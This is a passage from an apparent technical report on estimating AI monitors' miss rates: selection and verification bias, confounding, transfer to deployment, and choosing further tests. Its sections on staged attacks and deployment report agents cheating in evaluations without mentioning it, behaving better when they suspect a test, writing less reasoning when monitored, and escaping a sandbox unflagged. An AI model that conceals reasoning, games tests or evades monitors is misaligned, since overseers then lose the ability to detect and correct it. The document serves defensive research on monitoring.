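
"Unbiased" here means unbiased in large samples when the model is correctly specified. If the regression leaves out an important interaction, even selecting attacks only by their features can change the slopes, because the slopes are then averages over a different mix of attacks.

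For a single yes-or-no feature, the bias has a simple formula:

odds ratio in sample = true odds ratio × [k(long, missed) × k(short, caught)] / [k(long, caught) × k(short, missed)]

Suppose an attack's length has no effect on whether the monitor misses it, so the true odds ratio is 1. Reviewers keep every miss and half of the short catches, but only a fifth of the long catches, because those are tedious to read. The odds ratio in the sample, comparing long attacks with short ones, is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Bartlett and colleagues describe an exception, in which the chance of keeping an attack is the product of one factor that depends only on its length and another that depends only on its verdict. These factors cancel in the odds ratio, so the sample gives the correct value.

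Selecting attacks by the monitor's score is riskier than selecting them by its verdict. Suppose a researcher drops the attacks with the highest scores because they are too obvious. If long attacks tend to get lower scores, the researcher drops a smaller share of the caught long attacks than of the caught short ones, which distorts the slope for length. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* examines the same problem in medical data, with a true odds ratio of 1.5. The bias was very small when the chance of being in the data depended only weakly on the underlying measurement, and it grew as that dependence strengthened and as more data went missing.

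### Keeping only the attacks that beat an earlier monitor

A developer may test a new monitor only on attacks that the old one missed, since the old one already catches the rest. In the invented example below, subtlety and disguise were unrelated in the original 4,000 attacks. The old monitor had trouble with both, while the new one has trouble only with disguise.

| Attack | Number made | Number that beat the old monitor | New monitor's miss rate |
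|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subtle nor disguised | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Subtle only | 1,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Disguised only | 1,000 | 500 | 40% |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 40% |

Across all 4,000 attacks, the new monitor misses 25% of both the subtle and the conspicuous ones. Among the attacks that beat the old monitor, the new monitor misses 29% of the subtle ones and 35% of the conspicuous ones, so subtlety seems to make attacks easier to catch. A conspicuous attack usually needed a disguise to beat the old monitor, so 83% of the conspicuous attacks in this selected set are disguised, compared with 64% of the subtle ones.

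Beating the old monitor is a collider, the statistical term for a variable that two others both influence. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, selecting on a collider can cause bias, whereas a confounder can cause bias when it is left out of the analysis.

If the researcher has recorded disguise, adding it to the regression solves the problem in this example, because selection then depends only on features that the regression includes. This doesn't work if the two monitors share a weakness that nobody recorded, such as overlooking harm in long tables. A better solution is to run the new monitor on a random sample of the attacks that the old one caught.

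### Keeping only completed side tasks

A miss rate has to exclude attempts that caused no harm, but excluding them is also a form of selection. Suppose half of an agent's runs are careful and half are clumsy, and a monitor misses 30% of the attacks in careful runs and 10% of those in clumsy runs, regardless of the side task. The agent completes an easy side task in 90% of runs of either kind. It completes a hard one in 80% of careful runs and 20% of clumsy runs.

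The monitor misses 20% of completed easy attacks and 26% of completed hard ones, even though difficulty has no effect on how it judges a given run. The miss rate is higher for hard attacks because most clumsy runs don't complete the hard task and so aren't counted.

Griffin and colleagues checked how much their own results depended on excluding failures. They recalculated the miss rate with flagged failures counted as catches:

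misses / (completed attacks + flagged failures)

This lowered the highest rate from 20.8% to 17.5% for method 3 and from 6.4% to 5.4% for method 2. The change is small compared with the differences between methods. Nearly all of it comes from the sixth side task, which accounts for about 29 of the 31 failures behind the 17.5%. Agents completed that task only once in 105 attempts under the first three methods, so the study provides almost no evidence about how well the monitor would detect that kind of harm.

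No such check was possible for method 4. All its attacks came from runs chosen because the side task had succeeded. Griffin and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether the final attacks would still do the harm, so the 23.0% is less certain than its interval suggests.

### Recording the method and comparing within it

The easiest remedy is to include the recorded attack method, the degree of optimisation and the instructions in the regression. Publishing the instructions could help real attackers, so Feffer and colleagues suggest describing them by their thirteen dimensions instead.

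Labelling attacks only by method is too coarse. Within method 3, the miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, so two attacks with the same label can differ as much as attacks from different methods. If the more optimised attacks were also longer, length would still appear to raise the miss rate even in a comparison limited to method 3. The regression needs a separate category for each level of optimisation rather than a single slope, because the miss rate rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

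Comparing within methods also requires each method to have produced both kinds of attack. In the invented example of effort and length, the adjusted odds ratio of 1 has a wide 95% interval, from about 0.4 to 2.6, because there are few long low-effort attacks and few short high-effort ones. With 100 attacks for each of the four combinations of effort and length, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.8. The unbalanced design would need about 1,100 attacks to be as precise as the balanced design with 400. If every high-effort attack were long and every low-effort attack were short, no regression could separate the effect of effort from the effect of length.

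Optimising an attack may cause misses by making the attack subtler. Researchers should therefore adjust for optimisation when they test whether subtlety causes misses, but they should not adjust for subtlety when they test whether optimisation does.

An odds ratio can change after adjustment even when there is no confounding. Suppose being long multiplies an attack's odds of being missed by 4 under each of two attack methods, with equal numbers of long and short attacks in both. The miss rate rises from 5% for short attacks to 17% for long ones under one method, and from 50% to 80% under the other. When the methods are pooled, it rises from 27.5% to 48.7%, an odds ratio of only 2.5. Length and method are unrelated here, so there is no confounding. The odds ratio changes because odds ratios don't average the way differences between percentages do, so it is safer to compare predicted miss rates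 before and after adjustment.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can avoid having to list every confounder by comparing pairs of attacks that differ in only one feature. To test the effect of length, for example, a researcher lengthens a transcript without changing the harmful act and runs the monitor on both versions. The author, task and disguise are the same in both, so they can't explain a difference in the verdicts.

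Only pairs in which the monitor catches one version and misses the other help estimate the odds ratio. In an invented set of 200 pairs, the monitor catches both versions in 153, misses both in 20, misses only the long version in 18, and misses only the short version in 9. The estimated odds ratio is 18/9 = 2, but if length had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. Testing a good monitor takes many pairs, because it will catch both versions of most attacks.

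The corresponding regression is conditional logistic regression, which compares attacks only within a pair or group. Anything the attacks in a group share cancels out, as Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal show for repeated measurements of the same person. When a dataset contains many attacks per side task, the slopes also stay correct even if the researcher was more likely to include tasks that are hard for monitors.

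Editing an attack to make a pair can change more than one property. For example, padding may look out of place and make the monitor more likely to flag the attack. Length and visible reasoning are fairly easy to change alone, but subtlety is much harder because leaving less trace of the harm often requires a different harmful act.

Random assignment is the other way to deal with confounders that nobody has thought of. Before each run, the researcher randomly chooses, for instance, the agent's side task or the length of the main task. In a large enough sample, the groups will then be alike in everything else at the start. King and Zeng point out that random assignment rules out omitted-variable bias, and that it can't be combined with choosing cases by their outcome.

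Randomisation makes the groups comparable only when every run is kept in the group it was assigned to. If the researcher drops the runs in which the side task failed, the groups may no longer be alike. *A DAG-based comparison of interventional effect underestimation* gives the example of a randomised medical trial in which half the patients are at high risk and the treatment halves every patient's odds of an event in each of two periods. Patients who have an event in the first period drop out. By the second period, 38% of the remaining treated patients are at high risk, compared with 33% of the untreated, because the treatment kept more high-risk patients in the trial. The pooled odds ratio rises from 0.54 in the first period to 0.58 in the second, so the treatment looks weaker although its effect hasn't changed.

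A study of monitors should therefore report, for each assigned group, both the miss rate among completed attacks and the share of all runs that ended in unflagged harm. In the example of careful and clumsy runs, the harder side task raises the miss rate from 20% to 26% but lowers the share of runs ending in unflagged harm from 18% to 13%. Randomisation guarantees a fair comparison only for the share of runs ending in unflagged harm.

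Random assignment also works only for features that a researcher can set in advance. A researcher can randomly assign a long main task, but not a long transcript, because the agent determines how many steps it takes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of assigning a longer task, which may differ from the effect of transcript length itself.

### How much bias would it take?

Many existing datasets have no record of the attack method, and nobody can now assign features at random. A sensitivity analysis then asks how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to produce the observed result. For a confounder that is either present or absent:

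apparent ratio of miss rates = [1 + p1(R − 1)] / [1 + p0(R − 1)]

R is the factor by which the confounder multiplies the miss rate, p1 is the share of long attacks that have the confounder, and p0 is the share of short ones that do. The formula assumes that length has no effect. In the invented example of effort and length, R is 5, p1 is 90% and p0 is 10%, which gives a ratio of 3.3, exactly the ratio of 23% to 7%.

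For attack methods, R can be very large. The rise from 0.5% to 20.8% under method 3 is a factor of about 42. With an R that large, if 60% of long attacks and 40% of short ones came from the most optimised level, the formula gives an apparent ratio of 1.5. A modest, unrecorded imbalance could therefore fully explain a study's finding that a monitor missed long attacks 1.5 times as often as short ones. Convincing evidence that length itself matters would require a much larger ratio, or good reason to think that the methods were evenly mixed.

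*Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* applies similar calculations to selection in a health survey where some people refused to let researchers link their records. The odds ratio between smoking and having a bowel examination was 0.69 in the full data and 0.76 among those who consented, so selection introduced little bias. Reversing the association would have required much stronger selection, in which smokers and people who had been examined each had at most 0.37 times the odds of taking part. Researchers who keep a record of discarded attacks can likewise compare the full set with the selected one. Without that record, they can only guess at the selection rates and report how much the odds ratio changes under those guesses.

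## Whether the results carry over to deployed agents

A study could avoid all of these biases and still describe only the attacks in its own dataset. Developers want to know how often a monitor will miss misbehavior by agents doing real work. To estimate this from tests, a developer can sort attacks into kinds by their features and calculate:

expected miss rate = w1m1 + w2m2 + …

Each m is the monitor's miss rate for one kind of attack in the tests, and each w is that kind's share of real attacks. The estimate depends on four premises:

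- Staged attacks are as easy to miss as real misbehavior with the same features.
- The developer knows the mix of features in real attacks.
- The features have the same effects in deployment as in the tests.
- The agent and the monitor stay the same.

The mix is the easiest of these to deal with, because a developer who doesn't know it can at least try several.

### The mix of attacks

Medical researchers have studied this problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a study can misrepresent how well a test will work in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. A test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, is an average over mild and severe cases, so it changes with the mix of cases. This is called a spectrum effect. A monitor's sensitivity is its catch rate, or one minus its miss rate.

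The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies that sample the sick and the healthy separately tend to include people whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. Tests of monitors nearly always sample this way, taking staged attacks from one source and harmless runs from another. This design also can't show how likely a flagged run is to be harmful, because the researcher decided how many attacks to include.

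In this invented example, the monitor's miss rate for each kind of attack stays the same and only the mix changes.

| Kind of attack | Miss rate | Share in the test | Share if most agents are careless | Share if most agents conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous, undisguised | 2% | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Subtle, undisguised | 20% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Conspicuous, disguised | 10% | 25% | 5% | 20% |
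| Subtle, disguised | 50% | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| Overall miss rate | | 20.5% | 8.4% | 35.1% |

A developer who knows nothing about the mix can say only that the overall miss rate is between 2% and 50%. Publishing the rate for each kind is more useful than publishing the 20.5%, because readers can then apply whatever mix they think likely.

If the developer uses a logistic regression, they should predict a miss probability for every attack in the expected mix and then average the predictions. Predicting for an "average attack" gives a different answer. If half of the attacks have a 2% chance of being missed and half have a 50% chance, the monitor will miss 26% of them, but an attack halfway between the two on the logit scale has only a 12.5% chance of being missed.

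Reweighting can't account for kinds of attack that the tests left out. Suppose 10% of real attacks belong to an untested kind and the rest follow the careless mix. The monitor could miss none or all of the untested attacks, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 7.6% to 17.6%.

### Staged attacks and real misbehavior

Even with the right mix, the estimate will be wrong if real attacks are harder or easier to catch than staged ones with the same recorded features. Griffin and colleagues want to estimate the probability that, if a particular agent were deployed, the monitor would fail to flag the transcript containing its first dangerous action. They give three reasons why staged attacks are only a proxy for this. The researcher has instructed or retrained the agent, or edited its transcripts, so the deployed agent might never produce anything similar. The test environment may not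 resemble the real one. The researcher also chose the harmful side tasks in advance, and real misbehavior may not match any of them.

As in MALT, prompted agents can reveal instructions that the monitor doesn't see. Griffin and colleagues found that agents wrote about a "side task" that nobody appeared to have requested, and that monitors often quoted the phrase in their verdicts. This makes staged attacks easier to catch than real ones. But the missing instruction sometimes made an attack harder to catch, because the monitor concluded that the agent had imagined a request and made an honest mistake.

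Unprompted misbehavior can look quite different. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that broke the rules of cybersecurity exercises although nobody had told them to. Every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and the models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. A monitor that catches agents because they state their intentions could do much worse on these. (Cheating in an exercise is still not sabotage in deployment, so these cases are a proxy too.)

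Griffin and colleagues therefore ask for a "legitimacy argument", an explicit explanation of why results on staged attacks support a particular conclusion about deployment. If different attack methods give very different miss rates, a developer who relies on the lowest one must explain why the easily caught attacks are the realistic ones. If all the methods give similar rates, the developer must explain why an untried method wouldn't give a higher one.

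A common argument that the results carry over is that the test was deliberately severe. The researchers optimize the attacks and otherwise favor the attacker, so a monitor that still catches nearly everything should do at least as well in deployment. The extra severity is supposed to make up for differences between the test and deployment that nobody can measure.

Griffin and colleagues raise two objections. The more severe a test is, the easier it is to dismiss a high miss rate as unrealistic. A milder test avoids that problem, but it is hard to show that the test was severe enough, especially since artefacts can raise or lower the miss rate and some become apparent only afterwards.

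A developer can partly answer the first objection by deciding before the test what miss rate would change the deployment plan. The second objection is harder to answer, and it is a bigger problem for a model that predicts misses than for an estimate of the average miss rate. A severe test might give a believable upper limit on the overall miss rate, but the model's coefficients could still be wrong. Optimised attacks may be subtle in ways that real ones aren't, so the estimated effect of subtlety could be too large or too small.

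### Effects that differ between settings

Monitors usually missed less in tests when they could read the agent's reasoning, but in practice reading it can make them miss more. Anthropic, in its September 2026 account of four security incidents, reports that in one of them its monitoring pipeline flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it couldn't. In another incident, reading the reasoning helped. The pipeline would probably have missed that incident if the agent hadn't noticed the harm and described it.

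The two incidents show why a rater should record what the agent wrote about the harm in its reasoning, not just whether the reasoning was visible. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a separate incident and found that the agent often gave invalid justifications for its actions, which they warn could make monitoring harder. These incidents are single runs that came to attention because they were serious, so they show that the effect of visible reasoning can reverse but not how often it does.

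Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests hadn't included a situation like these, and it calls building representative tests an open research problem.

### The unit, the timing and the threshold

The alarm threshold may not carry over either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read signals inside an agent's neural network instead of its transcript. On one benchmark, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold that should have kept false alarms below 10%. The monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new cases, or 18.7%. If the new cases had resembled the old ones, a rate that high would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time.

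Another version of the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained harm at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, despite a high AUROC of 0.92. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many with far more false alarms than a developer would accept.

Gao argues that a monitor's results are interpretable only once the researcher has declared eight things, including the unit, the timing and the calibration.

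The unit is whatever a false alarm costs the developer, such as one task or one full run. A monitor may score each run many times, for instance after every few steps. If each reading of a harmless run has a false alarm rate of p and the n readings are independent, then:

false alarm rate per run = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per reading and reads each run ten times, 40% of harmless runs will trigger an alarm, assuming the readings are independent. Keeping the rate per run at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per reading. Real readings of the same run are correlated, so the rate per run could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

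A monitor that reads a run in ten parts misses an attack only when it flags none of the parts that contain evidence of harm. A regression with one row per part predicts whether the monitor will miss a given part, so it can't be used directly to forecast whether the monitor will miss the whole attack.

The timing of a monitor's score, before or after the agent acts, affects what it can catch. A monitor that reads the finished transcript may notice harm from its consequences, but one that has to approve each action in advance can't. Miss rates measured on finished transcripts therefore don't carry over to monitors that approve actions in advance.

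Calibration covers the harmless cases and the rule used to set the threshold. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among the harmless runs, they need at least 59 of those runs to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, and at least 299 for a limit of 1%. The calculation is the same as for a monitor with no misses.

These have to be independent units, so ten runs of each of 59 tasks may count as only 59 units. On one benchmark, Gao had 23 independent groups of harmless runs, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% false alarm rate. The monitor therefore had no valid threshold and raised no alarms. Gao recorded this as an abstention, because reporting a 0% false alarm rate would have made the monitor look successful.

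### Misses that nobody reviews

Developers can check their predictions against real misbehavior only if someone has found it. If people review only flagged runs, they will find only the harmful runs that the monitor caught, and its miss rate will appear to be zero.

Medical studies have the same problem when only patients with a positive test go on to have the definitive examination. Begg and McNeil (1988) list incomplete verification among the biases that affect studies of radiologic tests, and Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, call it partial verification bias. Begg and Greenes had published a correction in 1983, which for a monitor requires people to check some of the unflagged runs as well:

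estimated misses = unflagged runs × share of audited unflagged runs that are harmful

In an invented example, agents complete 100,000 runs. The monitor flags 200 of them, and reviewers find that 20 of those are harmful. The reviewers then audit a random 1,000 of the 99,800 unflagged runs and find one harmful run. That implies the monitor missed about 100 of about 120 harmful runs, or 83%. The estimate is very rough, because one harmful run in 1,000 is compatible with anywhere from about 3 to 550 misses.

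Finding nothing would not be very reassuring either. Dividing 3 by the sample size shows that up to 0.3% of the unflagged runs, or about 300, could still be harmful, which would mean a miss rate of 94%. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor missed no more than 20 harmful runs, the reviewers would have to audit roughly 14,000 unflagged runs and find no harmful ones.

The correction assumes that the choice of runs to audit depends only on the flag and other recorded features. If reviewers picked unflagged runs that employees had complained about, harmful runs would be overrepresented and the estimate would be too high.

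It also assumes that reviewers recognize harm when they read it. If they recognize only half of the harmful runs in the audit, the true number of misses is about twice the estimate. Reviewers are likely to miss some of the same subtle attacks as the monitor. They may also investigate flagged runs closely and skim the others, which Kohn and colleagues treat as a separate problem, differential verification bias.

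AISI estimated its cheating monitor's miss rate on examples that people had found by hand, and it describes its figures for cheating as lower bounds. If people mostly found the obvious examples, the true miss rate is higher than the estimate. The same applies to the cases that OpenAI's employees flagged.

Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which Anthropic discovered while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

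This search is much more thorough, but finding all four known incidents is statistically compatible with missing up to about 53% of such incidents. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew about those four. A random audit wouldn't settle the matter, because harm is so rare. If reviewers read 100,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the filter set aside and found nothing harmful, there could still be about 14,000 harmful ones, based on the audit alone.

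### What developers publish

Outsiders have much less information than this. GovAI concludes that they can't assess how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring works overall, and knows of no other company that has published information about its own. It recommends that companies report:

- the share of agents' output that monitors read, for each type of deployment
- the share of staged attacks that reach a human reviewer
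- the share of those attacks that the reviewer escalates
- the delay between an attack and its detection

GovAI also recommends making staged attacks similar to hypothetical real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

The first three figures matter because losses add up across the stages. Suppose monitors read 95% of runs and flag 80% of the attacks in them, later filters pass on 90% of the flagged attacks, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive. The developer then responds to only 62% of attacks. A regression of the monitor's misses covers only the second stage, but an attack's features may affect the others too. For example, a reviewer may dismiss a subtle attack that the monitor flagged.

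Offline monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted, so the delay before they catch an attack matters. An attack caught after three weeks may do much more harm than one caught within a minute, but both count the same in a miss rate.

### Agents that keep changing

The last premise, that the agent and the monitor stay the same, is false over any long period. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's tests of the properties that let monitors catch an agent. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

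Whether the results carry over may depend on how much an agent has to write down to solve a problem. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. If agents can do more without writing it down, giving monitors access to their reasoning may prevent fewer misses than it did in METR's tests with GPT-5.

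In AISI's sandbox test, the newest model, code-named DERWENT, escaped without setting off an alarm in 32% of its attempts, more than the earlier models except Claude Mythos 5.2, which did so in 45%. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that attacks that leave a larger trace remain easier to catch. AISI considers monitoring still useful, particularly for misbehavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in its effectiveness will reverse by itself.

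Agents may also behave differently when they think they are being tested or watched. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. So few runs lacked such thoughts that the test can't show how they affect misses. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. If agents know about the monitor in deployment but not in testing, the test may therefore underestimate the miss rate.

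Knowing that an agent suspects a test doesn't tell us how the suspicion changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Anthropic said almost nothing about whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

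peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in one environment that tempts models to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a few days and its author calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

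Such a drop would make natural misbehavior much harder to study. With a 10% miss rate, 1,000 test runs would produce about 34 misses if the agent cheated in 34% of them, but only 7 if it cheated in 7%. Seven misses are too few for a regression, and the remaining cases may not resemble what the agent does when it doesn't suspect a test.

A developer who replaces an agent or a monitor can test the old regression's predictions on new attacks. Suppose the regression predicts 20 misses in 200 attacks by the new agent, and the monitor misses 44. If the odds of a miss have risen by about the same factor for every kind of attack, re-estimating the intercept may be enough. If nearly all the extra misses are in runs with visible reasoning, the effect of visible reasoning has changed, and the developer needs to refit the regression.

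## Using the model to choose further tests

Refitting a regression requires new attacks, and the old regression can help choose them. The choice depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate the average miss rate, the developer needs tests spread over every kind of attack in the expected mix. To find unknown blind spots, it needs to test the kinds of attack it knows least about. To confirm a suspected blind spot, it needs many tests of one kind and a close comparison.

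Sampling a few answers per prompt can be enough to estimate a model's average failure rate but still miss many of the prompts that can cause failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a small language model 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

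### Estimating the average miss rate

In this invented case, a developer expects 80% of attacks to be conspicuous and 20% to be subtle. In earlier tests, the monitor missed 2% of conspicuous attacks and 30% of subtle ones, so its average miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. The developer can run 400 new tests to measure this rate more precisely. Splitting them proportionally, into 320 conspicuous attacks and 80 subtle ones, would waste tests on conspicuous attacks, because the monitor catches nearly all of them.

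For two groups, the variance of the estimated average is:

variance = W1² × m1(1 − m1)/n1 + W2² × m2(1 − m2)/n2

The variance is smallest when each group's number of tests is proportional to W × √(m(1 − m)), where W is the group's share of attacks and m is its miss rate. Jerzy Neyman published this rule, now called Neyman allocation, in 1934. Here the products for the two groups are 0.8 × 0.140 = 0.112 and 0.2 × 0.458 = 0.092, so the best split of tests is about 55 to 45.

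| Split | Conspicuous attacks | Subtle attacks | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 320 | 80 | 1.20 points |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 1.02 points |
| Neyman | 220 | 180 | 1.02 points |

The Neyman split cuts the variance by about 28%, and a proportional split would need about 556 tests to match it. An equal split does almost as well here, so the developer doesn't need accurate miss rates in advance.

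The tests now overrepresent subtle attacks, so the raw miss rate will overstate how often the monitor fails. Suppose the monitor misses 4 of the 220 conspicuous attacks and 54 of the 180 subtle ones. The raw miss rate is 58 out of 400, or 14.5%. Weighting each group by its expected share of attacks (80% conspicuous, 20% subtle) gives 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.5%, close to the true average. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that, in machine learning generally, testing a model on the cases it is least certain about will probably overstate its average error unless the analyst corrects for how the cases were chosen.

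If each attack in a pool of N has its own chance π of selection, the corresponding formula is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated miss rate = (1/N) × Σ y/π

The sum is over the tested attacks, and y is 1 if the monitor missed the attack and 0 if it caught it. An attack that had a one in ten chance of being selected represents ten attacks in the pool.

Neyman allocation can go badly wrong when the miss rates come from a small pilot. If the pilot has ten attacks from each group, there is an 82% chance that the monitor misses none of the conspicuous ones. If that happens, the formula, taken literally, gives that group no further tests. The estimate then stays about 1.6 points too low, however many subtle attacks the developer adds. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) found in *TS-Neyman* that rules that rely on a sparse pilot can do more than ten times worse than the ideal allocation.

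Their own method picks one test at a time. It draws a plausible variance for each group at random, given the results so far, then tests the group where one more result would most reduce the overall variance. A group with few results has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method keeps testing it. On a real dataset of online comments, the method's error was within about 8% of the best possible and 7% to 14% lower than when tests were split equally among the groups.

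A simpler precaution is to stay closer to a proportional split. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) tested image classifiers and found that Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than the baseline. Proportional allocation was more accurate on some of those tasks but did not achieve the large gains that Neyman allocation made on others.

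Morikawa and colleagues note that when tests differ in cost, each group's number of tests should also be divided by the square root of its cost per test. If a subtle attack cost four times as much to produce as a conspicuous one, the best split would be about 71 to 29.

Targeting helps most when failures are very rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrated its tests on inputs where language models were likely to fail, then reweighted the results. It reached relative standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates near 0.01% to 0.1%. Untargeted tests would need about 100 million answers to reach that precision at an error rate of 0.01%.

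Targeted selection can make the estimate unreliable if it gives some kinds of attack almost no chance of being tested. Suppose a pool has 10,000 attacks and one of them has a one in a thousand chance of selection. If the developer tests that attack and the monitor misses it, the miss counts as 1,000 misses and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated miss rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse. Developers can limit the error by giving every attack a minimum selection probability.

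### Looking for unknown blind spots

The obvious way to find more misses is to test the attacks with the highest predicted miss rates. Broadwater and Broadwater did the equivalent for unsafe answers. They took the prompts with no failures in five attempts, ranked them with models trained only on those early attempts, and checked which ones failed at least once in the 150 later attempts. They never put prompts with the same underlying intent in both the training data and the ranked data. The table gives the share of these hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth, for two language models.

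| How the tenth was chosen | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 10% |
| Longest prompts | 8% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 16% | 15% |
| Similarity to prompts that had failed | 24% | 17% |
| Gradient boosting | 25% | 19% |

The ranking helps, but logistic regression isn't the best tool for it. A developer might keep the regression to explain misses and use a tree-based model to choose tests. The study is about chatbots, and its automatic judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of answers, so the gains for monitors could be quite different.

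Even the best ranking left three quarters of the hidden failures outside the chosen tenth. Ranking by similarity also favours prompts that resemble known failures, so it is good at finding the limits of a known blind spot but poor at finding new ones unlike anything in the data.

To learn the most from further tests, the developer should choose the kinds of attack whose predicted miss rates have the widest intervals, rather than those with predictions closest to 50%. If the monitor has missed 100 of 200 attacks of some kind, nobody can say whether it will miss the next one, but the miss rate is almost certainly between 43% and 57%, so the developer would learn little from more tests. If it has missed one of two, the miss rate could be almost anything, and the developer would learn much more.

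Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) ran into this confusion in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, when they simulated choosing tax returns for audit. One of their rules added a bonus for uncertain predictions. It picked more people with high incomes, whose returns were harder to predict, but found no more unpaid tax than a rule without the bonus.

Searching hard for misses can also produce ambiguous ones. According to *Misalignment classifiers*, efforts to fool a classifier of intentional misalignment tend to produce transcripts where people disagree about the right label. This is less of a problem in tests with a defined side task, because the harm either happened or didn't. In other tests, reviewers who don't know the monitor's verdict should check each new miss before anyone calls it part of a blind spot.

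### Covering combinations systematically

Predictions and intervals both come from a model that may be wrong, so some tests should follow a plan that doesn't depend on that model. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) used such a plan to test image detectors in simulated scenes. Their five factors had 4, 10, 5, 9 and 3 levels, giving 5,400 combinations. They tested 100, chosen by balanced Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each level of a factor appear about equally often. For example, each of the ten objects appeared in ten tests.

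Phute and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, because they had 26 columns and few results. To measure a factor's importance, they removed its columns and recorded how much the fit worsened. This design can estimate the separate effect of each factor, but they say estimating interactions between factors would take more tests.

The tests were no longer balanced after the researchers dropped 14 of the 100. In those 14, the detector couldn't find the object even without an attack, so the results were meaningless. Six of them involved the same object, leaving only four results for it. A study of monitors will lose tests just as unevenly when agents fail at some side tasks more than others, so its designers should plan spare runs for the difficult combinations.

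Suppose the tests of a monitor cover four attack methods, five kinds of harm, three levels of subtlety, three lengths, and reasoning that is either visible or hidden, which makes 360 combinations. With 60 tests, each method can appear 15 times, each kind of harm 12 times, and each level of subtlety and each length 20 times. A stricter plan can also include each of the 20 pairs of method and harm three times, whereas 60 random draws would leave about one of those pairs untested.

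Three tests per pair can detect only some blind spots. If the monitor misses half of the attacks for one pair, there is still a 12.5% chance that it catches all three. The tests could also easily miss a blind spot that depends on three features at once. The plan lets the developer examine every broad region, then add tests where the monitor misses an attack.

### When the model chooses its own data

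A developer who refits the model after each round of tests and uses it to choose the next round creates a feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that such a loop can turn a small difference into a large one. In the paper's simplest model, one police officer visits one of two areas each day, with probabilities proportional to the crimes recorded so far in each, and records crime only in the area visited. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the system eventually sends the officer only to the second area, because more visits produce more records, which lead to more visits.

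Choosing kinds of attack in proportion to the misses found so far would have the same effect. Dividing misses by the number of tests removes the simplest version of the problem, but the model can still lead the developer to stop testing a kind of attack too early. If the monitor's true miss rate for that kind is 30%, there is a 17% chance that it catches the first five attacks. The model may then predict few misses, so the developer stops testing that kind and gets no new results that could correct the prediction.

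Ensign and colleagues correct the distortion by giving a discovery less weight the more likely the system was to look where it was made, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does. They also found that including crimes reported by residents reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Monitor misses that employees happen to notice may help a developer in the same limited way.

Choosing a share of the tests at random is a safeguard that sacrifices little. Henderson and colleagues simulated audits in which they used each rule to select 600 tax returns a year from more than 10,000 and to estimate the average underpayment. The bias is the average error over 20 repetitions, and the spread is the standard deviation of the error.

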